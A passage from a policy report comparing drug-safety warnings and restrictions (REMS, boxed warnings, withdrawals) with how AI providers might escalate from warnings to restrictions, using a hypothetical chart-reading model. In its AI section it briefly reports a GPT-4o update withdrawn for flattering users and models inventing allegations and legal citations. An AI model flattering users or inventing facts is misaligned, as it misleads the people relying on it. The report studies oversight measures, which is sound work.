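Before sending the warning, the provider should decide what evidence would lead it to soften or withdraw it, and set a date for the next review. If the provider withdraws the warning, it should write to former customers as well as current ones, because former customers will not see that the notice is gone.

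## When to replace a warning with a restriction

Suppose many pharmacists still accept doses without looking at the scanned chart, even after the provider has reworded its warning and the software company has added an alert. The provider can warn them again, or it can make the unsafe use difficult or impossible. Software that rejects scanned charts prevents that use whether or not pharmacists have read the warning.

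A restriction also takes something away from people who were using the product safely.

### From approval rules to withdrawal

| Measure | In medicine | For the chart-reading model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rule | An insurer pays only if the doctor justifies the prescription first | A hospital requires a supervisor's sign-off for scans |
| Changed default | Ordering software fills in the lower dose | The provider sends every request to the safer version unless a customer asks for the old one |
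| Required training or test | Patients need a liver test before each refill | A customer must test the model on fifty of its own scans first |
| Restricted access | Only certified doctors and pharmacies can supply the drug | Only verified customers can send scans |
| Withdrawal | The maker stops selling the drug | The provider switches the version off |

This order is approximate, since a slow approval rule can deter more people than a ten-minute training course. Insurers and employers can impose approval rules without waiting for the system's maker or a regulator.

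The FDA has had the power to impose a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) since 2007. Some of these programmes only inform people, through patient leaflets or letters to doctors, but most also set conditions on using the drug. The FDA's *What's in a REMS?* lists six kinds of condition: certified prescribers, certified pharmacies, supply only in certain settings such as hospitals, proof of a test or other safety step before each supply, monitoring of patients, and enrolment in a registry.

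The former programme for clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia, combined several of these conditions. Clozapine can cause a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Supplying it worked like this:

1. The psychiatrist and the pharmacy enrolled in the programme and became certified.
2. The psychiatrist enrolled the patient.
3. The patient had a blood test, and the psychiatrist reported the result.
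4. The pharmacist checked the enrolment and the result before handing over the drug.

A forgotten test could therefore stop the supply, whereas a doctor who forgets a test that a label merely recommends can carry on prescribing.

Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, the FDA can add such conditions to a drug already on sale only if leaflets and letters are not enough and it would otherwise withdraw the drug. The conditions must match the risk and must not unduly burden patients' access, and the FDA must explain publicly within 30 days how they will help. The company must assess the programme by 18 months, by three years and in the seventh year.

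*Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* reports that 63 drugs or drug classes had a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) in May 2023, and that 59 of those programmes set conditions on use. It describes the evidence that the programmes work as mixed.

### A restriction that arrived late

Epoetin and darbepoetin make the body produce more red blood cells, and doctors gave them to cancer patients with anaemia caused by chemotherapy. Trials then linked the drugs to blood clots and earlier death. The FDA added a boxed warning in March 2007. In 2010 it added a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), which required prescribers and hospitals to become certified, and doctor and patient to sign a form about the risks before each new course of treatment.

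*End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used a segmented regression, with breaks at the boxed warning and the REMS, to study 91,233 courses of chemotherapy in the US veterans' health system. At the peak, about 23% of chemotherapy patients received epoetin and 11% received darbepoetin. Use began to fall in 2005, two years before the warning. When the warning came out, use dropped by a further 4.3 percentage points for epoetin and 3.1 for darbepoetin. By 2012, about 1% of patients received each drug.

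The REMS therefore had almost no use left to reduce. The estimated changes in use after 2010 were positive, probably because a steep decline cannot continue below zero. But doctors were now starting treatment when patients were considerably more anaemic. The average hematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) at the start of treatment fell from 30% to 21%. Clots and deaths did not fall after either measure, though with so few people on the drugs a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

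The FDA viewed the programme less favourably. Its *Information on Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents (ESA)* describes data from outpatient cancer practices between 2006 and 2014. Fully introducing the REMS had minimal effect on how many patients received the drugs, how anaemic they were when they started, and whether the dose followed the label. Both findings may be right. A hematocrit of 21% is very low, around the level at which hospitals often give a transfusion, so the few veterans still starting the drugs may have been unusual patients. The consent form may not have made doctors more cautious with everyone else. The FDA ended the programme in 2017.

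Payment rules also make it harder to isolate the warning's effect. In 2007 Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, stopped paying for these drugs in cancer patients unless their haemoglobin was below a set level. Hoque and colleagues cite a study in which Medicare patients became 20.2 percentage points less likely to receive the drugs after both the warning and the payment limit. Veterans' doctors earn a salary and made no money from infusing the drugs. Use fell much more in Medicare than among veterans, which suggests that the payment limit mattered, but the veterans' doctors had already been cutting back for two years and had less left to cut.

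### What happened when a requirement ended

Ambrisentan treats high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. It went on sale in 2007 with required monthly liver tests and a boxed warning about liver damage, mainly because an older drug of the same type, bosentan, had harmed patients' livers. Later data showed that ambrisentan did not share the problem. In March 2011 the FDA removed both the warning and the testing requirement, but kept them for bosentan.

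*Removing the FDA's Boxed Hepatotoxicity Warning and Liver Function Testing Requirement* (Feldman, Mahesri and colleagues, 2024) compared the two drugs using claims from three large American insurance databases.

| | Ambrisentan | Bosentan |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate change in monthly users per million people | +1.50 | +0.55, not significant |
| Immediate change in testing before the first supply | −13.1 points | −5.4 points, not significant |
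| Immediate change in testing before the first refill | −26.4 points | −4.3 points, not significant |
| Typical share tested before the first supply, earlier and later | 77.2%, then 71.1% | 71.7%, then 75.3% |
| Typical share tested before the first refill, earlier and later | 60.0%, then 37.1% | 61.5%, then 58.1% |

About ten people per million were taking ambrisentan just before the change, so the jump in use was roughly 15%. Feldman and colleagues suggest that doctors may have believed the new safety data, or that the nuisance of the tests may have been putting them off the drug. The warning, the requirement and the official view of the risk all changed in the same month, so the study cannot separate their effects.

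The testing figures are more informative. Even while the tests were compulsory, only about 60% of patients had a recorded test before their first refill. Insurance claims may miss some tests, but some patients clearly got refills without one. Testing before the first supply stayed high after 2011, perhaps because doctors order blood tests for very ill patients anyway. The researchers also counted any hospital stay as a test. Testing before the first refill fell much further, so the requirement seems to have mattered most for the repeated check.

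People may stop following a warning over time. Follow-up tests for the diabetes drug troglitazone nearly stopped when the FDA only recommended them. After a warning, a hospital could probably trust its pharmacists to check the first few scans, but it has more reason to enforce the check on the sixtieth.

### Insurers that did nothing

Insurers could act on a boxed warning without waiting for the FDA to restrict a drug. To check whether they did, Dhruva, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between FDA Black Box Warnings and Medicare Formulary Coverage Changes*, compared Medicare plans' lists of covered drugs before each of ten new boxed warnings with the lists one and two years later. The warnings were issued between 2007 and 2013 for nine drugs, and all concerned death or heart problems. Each drug had an alternative with no boxed warning. A plan could drop the drug, require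 approval in advance, or make patients try another drug first.

Coverage had tightened one year after four of the ten warnings and two years after five. Two years after seven of the ten, most plans still covered the drug without any of these restrictions. The results varied a great deal between drugs.

| Drug and year of warning | Plans covering it freely before | One year after |
|---|---|---|
| Rosiglitazone (diabetes), 2011 | 57% | 32% |
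| Varenicline (smoking), 2009 | 60% | 51% |
| Dronedarone (heart rhythm), 2011 | 82% | 72% |
| Ketoconazole (fungal infections), 2013 | 100% | 84% |
| Propylthiouracil (overactive thyroid), 2010 | 100% | No significant change |
| Pioglitazone (diabetes), 2007 | 67% | 73% |

Medicare plans did not closely match their restrictions to the strength of the warning. The FDA warned doctors to use propylthiouracil only in patients who could not tolerate the alternative, and the plans changed nothing. But the share of plans that restricted varenicline rose from 21% to 49% after its warning, which the FDA later withdrew. Medicare lets plans add restrictions at any time after a new boxed warning, so its rules do not explain why the plans did not act on propylthiouracil.

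Dhruva and colleagues did not measure prescriptions or patients' health, so their study shows who adopted restrictions but not whether the restrictions worked. A natural next study would compare prescribing in plans that tightened coverage with prescribing in plans that did not. Since all the plans faced the same warning, a difference between the groups would suggest that the restrictions had an effect, as long as their prescribing trends had been similar beforehand.

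### Restrictions on AI systems

The only direct comparison of a prompt with a restriction in AI is Anthropic's test of permission requests against an automated check in its coding agent. The permission requests let through 910 dangerous commands, and the automated check let through 116, about an eighth as many. A full comparison would also count the harmless commands that the check blocks. Anthropic made the automated check the default in 2026.

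Other companies have taken similar steps, sometimes after a notice had failed.

- **Changed default.** In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating the ages of ChatGPT users and giving apparent minors a more restricted version. An adult whom the system misjudges can prove their age.
- **Removed feature.** ChatGPT users could once tick a box that let search engines find a conversation they had shared, and small print beside it explained this. Private conversations turned up in search results anyway, and OpenAI removed the option at the end of July 2025.
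- **Removed feature for one group.** Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, already showed a notice in every chat that its characters were not real people. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and it set a deadline of 25 November.
- **Limited access.** In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before they could use some of its advanced models through the API.
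- **Withdrawn version.** In April 2025 OpenAI took back an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the updated model flattered users too much.

A company can move through several levels of restriction quickly. In January 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, X first limited image generation on its platform to paying subscribers, which left the harmful use available to anyone willing to pay. Within a week, it announced a block on editing photos of real people into revealing clothing, which applied to subscribers too.

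When a company changes a product for everyone on the same day, it has no unaffected users to compare against to see what the change achieved. If a restriction can safely be delayed by two weeks in some places, the staged release used to test warnings works equally well for the restriction.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A developer that hosts its own model can replace a faulty version that people are already using, whereas a drug company cannot change tablets already in people's cupboards. If the developer redirects every request from the March version to the June version tonight, the pharmacist's software will read decimal points correctly tomorrow, even if neither she nor the software company has heard of the fault. However, other hosts may keep serving the old version, as Amazon did for months after Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku.

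Downloaded weights are more like the tablets. In November 2025 Google removed its Gemma models from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, after a US senator complained that Gemma had invented a criminal allegation against her. Google said it had never meant Gemma for consumers asking factual questions. But Gemma's weights were already public, so the removal didn't affect copies on other people's computers.

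The developer of such a model can stop offering the faulty version, publish a better one, and ask hosts and sharing sites to take the old one down, but it cannot make anyone delete a copy. A hospital that runs the model itself can still block scans in its own software, and only the hospital can impose that restriction. The developer therefore depends on its warning reaching the hospital. It should consider restrictions before it releases the weights, because it has few afterwards.

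A developer that hosts its own AI system has more power over it than the FDA has over a drug, and faces fewer checks. The FDA must show that milder measures are insufficient and explain its restrictions publicly. A developer can usually remove a feature overnight under its own terms of service. If the developer makes the wrong decision, it disrupts every customer at once, including hospitals that had built a safe routine around the old version.

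### What restrictions cost

Clozapine shows how a restriction can keep a useful drug from patients. It is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatment. An estimated 20% to 30% of people with schizophrenia might benefit from it, but fewer than 10% typically receive it. The FDA removed the REMS in June 2025, after patients and carers said that it sometimes made the drug harder to get (FDA, 2025). The agency concluded that the boxed warning and the rest of the label were now enough, and it still recommends the blood tests.

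*Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) followed 201,335 American adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. New clozapine prescriptions did not jump when the FDA announced the discontinuation in February 2025, but they rose steadily afterwards. The average rate went from 9.9 per 10,000 patients a month before the announcement to 15.0 after it. The share of patients taking clozapine in an average month rose only from 6% to about 7%.

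The rise in the rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The number of new users fell from 154 a month to 140, and the rate rose only because the number of patients in the database fell by roughly two-fifths. If the patients who remained were sicker or in closer contact with specialists, the rate would have risen without any change in doctors' behaviour. Preusch and colleagues measured prescribing but not blood tests, so their study cannot show whether testing continued after the requirement ended.

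*Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* reports a survey in which two-thirds of the responding doctors who prescribed clozapine thought the programme's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. That group would not have included doctors who didn't prescribe clozapine at all because of the paperwork.

AI users resist too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which distressed some users who had grown attached to the older model. The company restored it for paying users within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. A provider that expects such a reaction can announce the date of the change early and let people export their work. Otherwise, some will move to a product with weaker safeguards.

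The benefit lost to a restriction can be weighed against the harm it prevents. Suppose the model saves a pharmacist one minute per scanned chart, or about 17 hours per 1,000 charts, and misreads one dose per 1,000 charts. With the alert, staff catch 60% of the misread doses, so 0.4 wrong doses per 1,000 charts get through. If staff read the scans unaided, they might let 0.2 through. Blocking scans would then prevent one wrong dose for every 83 hours of extra work. Most hospitals would accept that extra work to avoid a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner, though perhaps not of a vitamin. If a better alert helped staff catch 80% of the misread doses, the model would be as safe as unaided reading, and blocking scans would add work without preventing any wrong doses.

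### A rule for escalating

Regulators can take years to move from warnings to restrictions. In 2014, European authorities strengthened the warnings on valproate, an epilepsy drug that harms unborn children. They later reviewed the drug again because of concerns that those measures had not worked well enough, and found that women were still not always getting the right information in time (EMA, *PRAC recommends new measures to avoid valproate exposure in pregnancy*). In March 2018, they endorsed a ban on using it in pregnancy for migraine or bipolar disorder, and for epilepsy unless no other treatment works, along with a pregnancy prevention programme (EMA, *New measures to avoid valproate exposure in pregnancy endorsed*, 2018).

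The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2024) suggests first checking a safety measure after, for example, 12 to 24 months and completing an overall evaluation within four years. Companies should define success under the guideline before they look at the results. If a measure misses its target, they may need to find out why before anyone changes it. The guideline reserves controls such as compulsory certification for rare cases where a serious risk remains despite labels and education.

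The principles carry over to AI, but the timetable does not, since a model may be gone within a year and a provider can read its logs every day. For the chart-reading model, a workable version would be:

| When | What to check | Result that justifies a step | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning goes out | Whether one failure could kill, and whether a safe version exists | Yes to both | Move everyone to the safe version now, and warn them about past errors |
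| Two weeks | Whether a named person at each hospital can describe the fault | Fewer than 90% can | Deliver the warning again |
| Six weeks | Share of scanned doses that staff accept without opening the scan | More than half the starting share | Turn scans off by default |
| Three months | The same share, at hospitals that turned scans back on | More than a tenth of doses | Require a test and a named supervisor |
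| Six months | The same share | Still more than a tenth | Block scans or retire the version |

No study establishes these percentages, and each provider should set its own based on how bad the harm is. The second row is there so that a provider doesn't restrict a product because of a warning that nobody received. If a single failure could kill someone and no safe version exists, the provider should block the use while it looks for a fix, because six weeks is too long to wait.

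The rule counts unopened scans because wrong doses are too rare to measure in a small sample. At 0.4 per 1,000 charts, a sample of 500 would usually contain none. Telling a rate of 0.4 from a target of 0.1, with about a 5% chance of error either way, would mean comparing roughly 30,000 charts with the originals. A large hospital group could do that over several months, and should if it can, since staff may open a scan without reading it.

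Each restriction also needs a review date. Before the FDA lifted the clozapine programme, it asked whether the risk had changed, whether clinicians now understood it, and whether they were doing the blood tests. A provider could ask the same questions about scanned charts with each new version. If the fault is gone, it can lift the block. If the fault remains but staff now check reliably, it can go back to a warning and keep counting the checks, since the ambrisentan case suggests that people may stop repeating a check once nobody requires it.

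## Predicting the effect of a revised AI warning

Under an escalation rule, a provider waits weeks or months to learn whether its warning worked. If it could predict the effect, it could skip a warning that was likely to fail and restrict the product at once. The drug warnings that Morrow and colleagues studied in four countries cut prescribing by an average of 5.8%, but the effects varied so much that this average is a poor forecast for any one warning. The provider also needs to know why some warnings worked far better than others.

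### Rosiglitazone, fluoroquinolones and bupropion

In May 2007 a medical journal published a pooled analysis of trials suggesting that rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, raised the risk of heart attacks. Rawson and Ross Terres (2013), in *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*, counted the patients who received the drug each month. The number had risen by 63% in three years and peaked in the month of the publication. It had fallen by 26% by October, before the Canadian regulator sent out its own warning in November, and by 70% by December 2010. Rawson and Ross Terres, who worked for the drug's maker, could not separate the effects of the journal article, the regulator's warning and press coverage.

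The pattern was similar elsewhere. Use in American doctors' offices fell by 60% over 16 months in which the FDA issued three advisories, according to MDedge's *Disparity Seen in Decline of Glitazone Use*. In Australia, use fell from 1.96 daily doses per 1,000 people in January 2007 to under 0.50 in May 2009, according to *Utilisation trends of rosiglitazone and pioglitazone in Australia*.

Existing patients also stopped taking rosiglitazone. Of the US veterans who were taking it in April 2007, 86.7% had stopped by the end of June 2008, according to AJMC's *The Avandia Saga*. The veterans' health system had also removed the drug from its standard list, so the FDA's warning accounts for only part of the decline.

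The usual explanation, that doctors had a close alternative in pioglitazone, a drug of the same type, is partly right. Veterans who got a replacement typically got pioglitazone, and in Australia it overtook rosiglitazone in September 2008. But American use of pioglitazone fell by 9% while rosiglitazone use fell by 60%, so some doctors must have turned to other diabetes drugs or prescribed no replacement. *FDA Warning and Removal of Rosiglitazone From VA National Formulary* reports that blood sugar control may have worsened among veterans who stopped rosiglitazone without a replacement.

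Comparing Canadian patients with each other gives better evidence that alternatives matter. The regulator had withdrawn approval for using rosiglitazone alone and reminded doctors not to use it in three-drug combinations. By the end of 2010, use had fallen by 80% among patients taking it alone but by 65% among those taking it with two or more other drugs. The regulator had warned against both uses, but patients on several drugs had probably run out of other options.

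The FDA strengthened the boxed warning on fluoroquinolone antibiotics several times. In 2016 it advised doctors not to use them for sinusitis, bronchitis and simple urinary infections unless other treatments were unsuitable. Sankar, Swanson and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Fluoroquinolone Prescribing Rates With Black Box Warnings*, examined 2.7 million visits by Medicare patients with these conditions. After the 2016 warning, the share of visits with a fluoroquinolone prescription fell by 0.77 percentage points, a relative drop of about a tenth.

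The warning may not have caused even this drop. Prescribing was already falling by about 0.10 points a month before the warning, and by only about 0.04 afterwards. If the earlier trend had continued, prescribing would have been just as low 13 months later without any warning (0.77 / 0.06). The same analysis shows a jump of 3.42 points after a 2013 warning about nerve damage. A warning is unlikely to have led doctors to prescribe more, so the straight trend lines probably fit the data badly.

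*Fluoroquinolone prescribing to older adults following FDA boxed warnings* (Jia, Flory and colleagues, 2026) compares prescribing of fluoroquinolones with that of three other classes of antibiotic that received no new warning. Prescribing of all four classes was declining before 2016 and declined more slowly afterwards. The trend for fluoroquinolones changed no more than the trend for macrolides, the main comparison. Jia and colleagues attribute the declines to hospital programmes that discourage unnecessary antibiotics. Their data did not include diagnoses, so they could have missed a fall confined to the three conditions that the FDA named.

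In December 2018 the FDA warned that fluoroquinolones could cause tears in the aorta, the body's main artery, and named older people and patients with high blood pressure among those at risk. In *Impact of the US Food and Drug Administration warning regarding increased risk*, Rizk, Slejko and colleagues (2024) found no change in the level or trend of prescribing to these patients. Their prescriptions did fall by 11% from 2018 to 2019, but prescriptions to everyone else fell by 15%.

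European results are also inconsistent. In Britain and the Netherlands, new prescriptions for fluoroquinolones trended down after regulators acted in 2018 and 2019, and up after they acted again in 2020, according to *Impact of Pharmacovigilance Interventions Targeting Fluoroquinolones on Antibiotic Use*. Covid-19 probably affected the later figures.

Bupropion provides the cleanest comparison for varenicline, because the FDA put a boxed warning about psychiatric effects on both stop-smoking drugs in 2009. Shah and Shah (2017), in *Trends in utilization of smoking cessation agents*, used a national survey to follow smokers whose doctors had told them to quit. The share using varenicline fell from 22.1% in 2007 to 9.2% in 2014. The share using bupropion did not change significantly, although the survey could have missed a small fall.

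### Why the effects differ

Shanmugam and colleagues suggest that a boxed warning's effect depends on how severe the danger is, how good the evidence is, whether alternatives exist and how well the FDA communicates the warning. No single factor explains the results. A torn aorta is at least as frightening as a heart attack, but the 2018 warning that fluoroquinolones could cause one had no effect. Doctors had alternatives to fluoroquinolones, but prescribing fell no faster than for other antibiotics. The evidence about montelukast is mixed, but new use dropped by nearly 30% after its warning.

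How new the information is may matter as much as how serious it is. Doctors had been hearing about the dangers of fluoroquinolones for years and were already prescribing them less. Antidepressants, including bupropion, had carried a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts since 2004. Varenicline had been on the market for only three years, and its psychiatric risks were in the news. Rosiglitazone was a bestseller that doctors had thought safe for the heart.

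An alternative helps most when the warning names it. Georgi, Tesch and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of safety warnings for fluoroquinolones on prescribing behaviour*, note that safety warnings usually don't name one. A doctor who reads that an antibiotic is dangerous still has to work out what to prescribe instead.

Press coverage can change people's behavior quickly without having much long-term effect. After a television broadcast about the sleeping pill zolpidem, almost 10% of its users stopped taking it in the same month, while use of similar pills did not change, according to *Interrupted Time Series Analysis of Changes in Zolpidem Use*. This effect seems to have been temporary. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* describes dips in antidepressant use in Britain and the Netherlands during periods of intense coverage, but use still doubled over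 the decade.

Whether people already use the product matters too. Most montelukast patients stayed on the drug, whereas most veterans taking rosiglitazone stopped. The kind of harm may partly explain the difference. A patient who has taken montelukast for five years without any change of mood has some evidence that it is safe for them, but a patient learns very little about next year's risk of a heart attack from five years on rosiglitazone without one.

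AI faults also differ in whether users can notice them. If the pharmacist in the running example has checked forty scanned charts and found every dose correct, she has a weak reason to discount a warning about misread doses. If the warning is about a fault she could not have noticed, such as the software sending patient records to the wrong server, she can't judge it from her experience. Existing users should therefore respond more to warnings about hidden faults, if they realise the faults are hidden.

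These explanations came after the results, and the comparison includes more factors than drugs, so nobody can use them to calculate how many percentage points an alternative adds to a warning's effect. But they are good enough for judging whether a particular warning is likely to do better or worse than average.

### Marketing after a warning

Drug makers also react to warnings, which may explain part of what looks like doctors' response. *The Effect of FDA Advisories on Branded Pharmaceutical Firms' Valuations* (Conti, Huskamp and Berndt, 2011) compared marketing to doctors before and after FDA advisories issued for nine drugs between 2004 and 2009.

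| Marketing by the drug's maker | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | No significant change | −46% |
| Visits by sales representatives | −29% | −45% |
| Advertisements in journals | −83% | −84% |
| Free samples | No significant change | No significant change |

None of the reductions was significant after a year. The maker of the cholesterol drug Crestor was an exception and increased its spending.

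Economists disagree about whether drug marketing mainly informs doctors or mainly persuades them. If it informs them, a company with new safety information has no reason to cut its marketing, and might even spend more to explain the change. If it persuades them, a warning makes each sales visit less effective, so the company spends less. The cuts in marketing after warnings are more consistent with persuasion.

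Competitors also reacted to the warnings. Where the drug with the warning dominated its market, makers of competing branded drugs spent 49% more on marketing after three months and 29% more after six. Conti and colleagues found no significant change across the competitors of all nine drugs, so the finding depends on a smaller group they selected by market position.

So a study that attributes a 10% fall in prescribing to a warning may be measuring the combined effect of the warning, the lost sales visits and the rival's campaign. This could also help explain the difference between the two stop-smoking drugs. Varenicline's maker cut its promotion significantly within six months of an advisory. Bupropion was available as a generic, and companies rarely promote generics, so there was little marketing to cut.

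An AI developer is unlikely to stop advertising a model just because it misreads scanned charts, and may be promoting a new model in the same week as the warning. A forecast that uses unadjusted figures from drug warnings will therefore probably overestimate the effect on the developer's own customers, unless a competitor starts advertising that its model reads scans correctly.

### Three AI revisions

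The three changes below, which a developer might make, differ on nearly every factor. Nobody has measured any of them directly, so the numbers are judgements informed by the drug results.

Existing customers have little reason to reread a model card, so any effect of adding a limitation to it will come from prospective customers who read it while choosing a model. If 10% of prospective customers read the limitations and 30% of those readers choose something else, new adoption falls by 3%, which is too small a drop for most developers to distinguish from ordinary variation. The effect could be much larger if journalists report the limitation, as they did with the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5.

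Suppose the developer writes to the software companies whose products read charts, telling them not to send scans to the March version and recommending the June version. This warning is specific, it goes straight to people who can act on it, and switching costs them almost nothing. Restrictions that British regulators sent by letter reduced prescribing by 42% on average, though warnings in general probably have a smaller effect. If 80% of companies read the message, 70% of those accept that it applies to them and 60% of those act within three months, about a third will comply (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.34).

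The actual change in use could be far from a third, because a few large companies may send most of the scans. Suppose one company sends half of them, a hundred small companies send the rest, and each company has a one-in-three chance of complying. The expected fall is 33%, but a fall close to that is very unlikely. Scans would fall by about 17% if the large company ignored the warning and by about 67% if it complied, so the developer should phone that company before doing anything else.

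A general on-screen caution such as "This assistant may make mistakes" gives users no new information, names no alternative and describes no particular harm. Users also soon stop noticing warnings that are always there. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, even an explicit warning about a flattering chatbot lowered users' trust in it but did not clearly reduce its influence. The best forecast is that a general caution will not detectably change how often pharmacists open the scan.

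| Revision | Forecast after three months | What could make the forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation on the model card | Under 3% fewer new customers | Press coverage |
| Warning against one use, sent to deployers | About a third less of that use, with a range from 10% to 70% | One large customer's decision |
| General on-screen caution | No detectable change in checking | Many users who have never used AI |

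### A forecast with the montelukast figures

Suppose a developer issues a serious warning about a whole model, and it reaches customers as forcefully as a boxed warning reaches doctors. The model has 1,000 existing deployments and would normally gain 100 a month, reaching 2,200 after a year. Montelukast offers a rough guide to the warning's effect. New use of the drug fell by 29% at once (1.7 out of 5.8 per 1,000), and existing use fell by about 5% in a little over two years, or roughly 2.5% a year.

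- New deployments: 1,200 × 0.29 = 348 fewer
- Existing deployments: 1,000 × 0.025 = 25 fewer
- Total: 373 fewer out of 2,200, or 17%

More than 90% of the effect comes from potential customers who never sign up. Three weeks after the warning, the developer would have about 20 fewer sign-ups and one or two more departures, and might wrongly conclude that nobody had noticed it.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

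- Companies choosing an AI model respond to a warning as doctors did to montelukast's.
- New adoption drops at once and stays down for the whole year.
- Without the warning, no deployment would have ended during the year.
- The 2.5% consists of customers who leave because of the warning.

The last assumption is doubtful, because the drop in new use could by itself explain the decline in existing use of montelukast. If no existing customer leaves because of the warning, the loss is 348 deployments, or 16%. If existing use of montelukast would otherwise have kept rising slightly, the shortfall was nearer 4.4% a year, and the loss is 392 deployments, or 18%. The estimated loss therefore depends little on how many existing customers leave because of the warning.

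The predicted total loss depends much more on the drop in new use. The confidence interval for that drop is 1.3 to 2.2 per 1,000, or 22% to 38%, which gives a total loss of 13% to 22%. This range covers only the statistical uncertainty about one drug. If the right comparison is the 2018 warning about fluoroquinolones, the predicted loss is zero.

The same drop in new adoption would also have a smaller effect on a product that was growing more slowly. Montelukast gained new users each month equal to about 3% of its existing users, whereas this model gains 10%. If the model gained only 10 deployments a month, the loss would be about 60 out of 1,120, or 5%.

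### When replacing the model creates new users

A patient can take the same tablet for twenty years, but a company that builds on an AI model usually has to move to another version when the developer retires the old one. At that point an existing customer has to make a decision much like a new customer's. If *s* is the share of existing customers who make a fresh choice during the year, and they respond as new customers do, the number of lost deployments is

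348 + 1,000 × [0.29*s* + 0.025(1 − *s*)]

| Existing customers who choose again | Deployments lost | Share of 2,200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 373 | 17% |
| Half | 506 | 23% |
| All | 638 | 29% |

A warning that arrives shortly before a model is retired could have a much larger effect than the same warning just after. A developer that wants customers to act could send a reminder with the retirement notice, when customers' engineers are already testing models.

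Three things weaken this effect. Customers who request the model by a general name may move to the new version automatically. Those who do choose will often prefer the same developer's next model, because their software already works with it. And if the new version reads scans correctly, the old warning gives customers no reason to leave. The developer should expect losses near the bottom of the table only if the fault persists and the developer repeats the warning on the new version's card.

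Replacement also makes old experience less useful. The pharmacist's forty correct doses came from the March version and are weak evidence about September's. She may not know the version has changed, so she may feel experienced with a product that is new to her.

### Tesla's driver alerts

One of the largest attempts outside medicine to change behaviour by revising a warning involved Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Autopilot can steer within a lane and control speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In December 2023, after an investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla recalled more than two million cars and sent them an over-the-air software update with stronger alerts and checks to keep drivers attentive.

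The drug results suggest a modest effect. Nearly every car would get the update, but almost all the recipients would be existing users who had already driven many miles without incident. The danger was familiar, the alerts would repeat on every journey, and drivers had no equally convenient alternative.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had been enough. It cited crashes in cars that already had the update and the results of its own early tests. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could easily reverse that part.

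This fits the forecast but does not prove that the update failed, because some crashes would have happened even if the new alerts had prevented half of them. To estimate the effect, NHTSA would need the number of crashes per mile driven with Autopilot on, before and after the update, and would have to adjust for changes in where and how people used it. Releasing the update to randomly chosen cars first would have given better evidence, but delaying it for the other cars would have been hard to justify for a safety defect.

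### Lawyers and invented citations

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Newspapers around the world covered the case, and courts and bar associations have since repeatedly warned lawyers to check what AI systems give them.

By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions about invented material from AI, although this warning should work well in theory. The risk is specific, the evidence is beyond dispute, and the lawyer personally faces the consequences of a mistake. Lawyers can also reliably check each case in a legal database in a minute or two.

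We can't tell from that number whether the warnings failed, because lawyers' use of AI grew at the same time. Suppose that in one year lawyers use AI for 10,000 filings and one in 1,000 contains an invented case, which makes 10 bad filings. Two years later they use it for 100,000 filings, and the warnings have halved the rate to one in 2,000. The number of bad filings has still risen from 10 to 50, even though each filing is half as likely to contain an invented case.

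The count could mislead in other ways too. Judges and opposing lawyers now look for invented cases, so they catch more of them, which raises the count. Newer models may invent fewer cases, which would lower the rate even if the warnings had no effect. Many of the people in the database represented themselves and may never have seen guidance written for lawyers.

A court could settle much of this by checking every citation in a random sample of a few thousand filings from each year, which would give a rate of false citations instead of a count. To separate the effect of the warnings from that of improving models, the court would also need to know which filings involved AI, and people who broke a rule requiring them to disclose AI use are unlikely to admit it.

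The count does show that many people are unmoved by a famous warning or unaware of it. If one failure led to a death instead of a $5,000 fine, hundreds of known failures would justify a restriction. A court could, for example, have its filing software reject any brief that cites a case not found in a legal database.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Drug studies mostly measure the behavior of doctors, who stand between the product and the patient, whereas most people use chatbots without an intermediary. Doctors also have a professional duty to follow the evidence and may be sued for ignoring a boxed warning. The zolpidem broadcast is one of the few warnings in this report that went straight to the public, and the response was smaller and briefer than researchers had seen after regulators' own warnings about the drug.

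Few regulators can compel an AI developer to issue a warning, and fewer can follow it with stricter measures. Cars are an exception, as Tesla's recall shows. Drug regulators regularly follow warnings with stricter measures. *Trends in fluoroquinolone prescribing in UK primary and secondary care* (Hamilton, Darley and colleagues, 2024) reports that the British regulator restricted fluoroquinolones in January 2024 to cases where they were "absolutely necessary", partly because it believed that its earlier guidance had not changed prescribing. *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022* reports that alerts about fast-acting fentanyl had a limited effect in the Spanish province of Santa Cruz de Tenerife until the authorities imposed stricter measures. If doctors take a warning more seriously because they know stricter measures may follow, an AI developer's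 warning will lack that influence.

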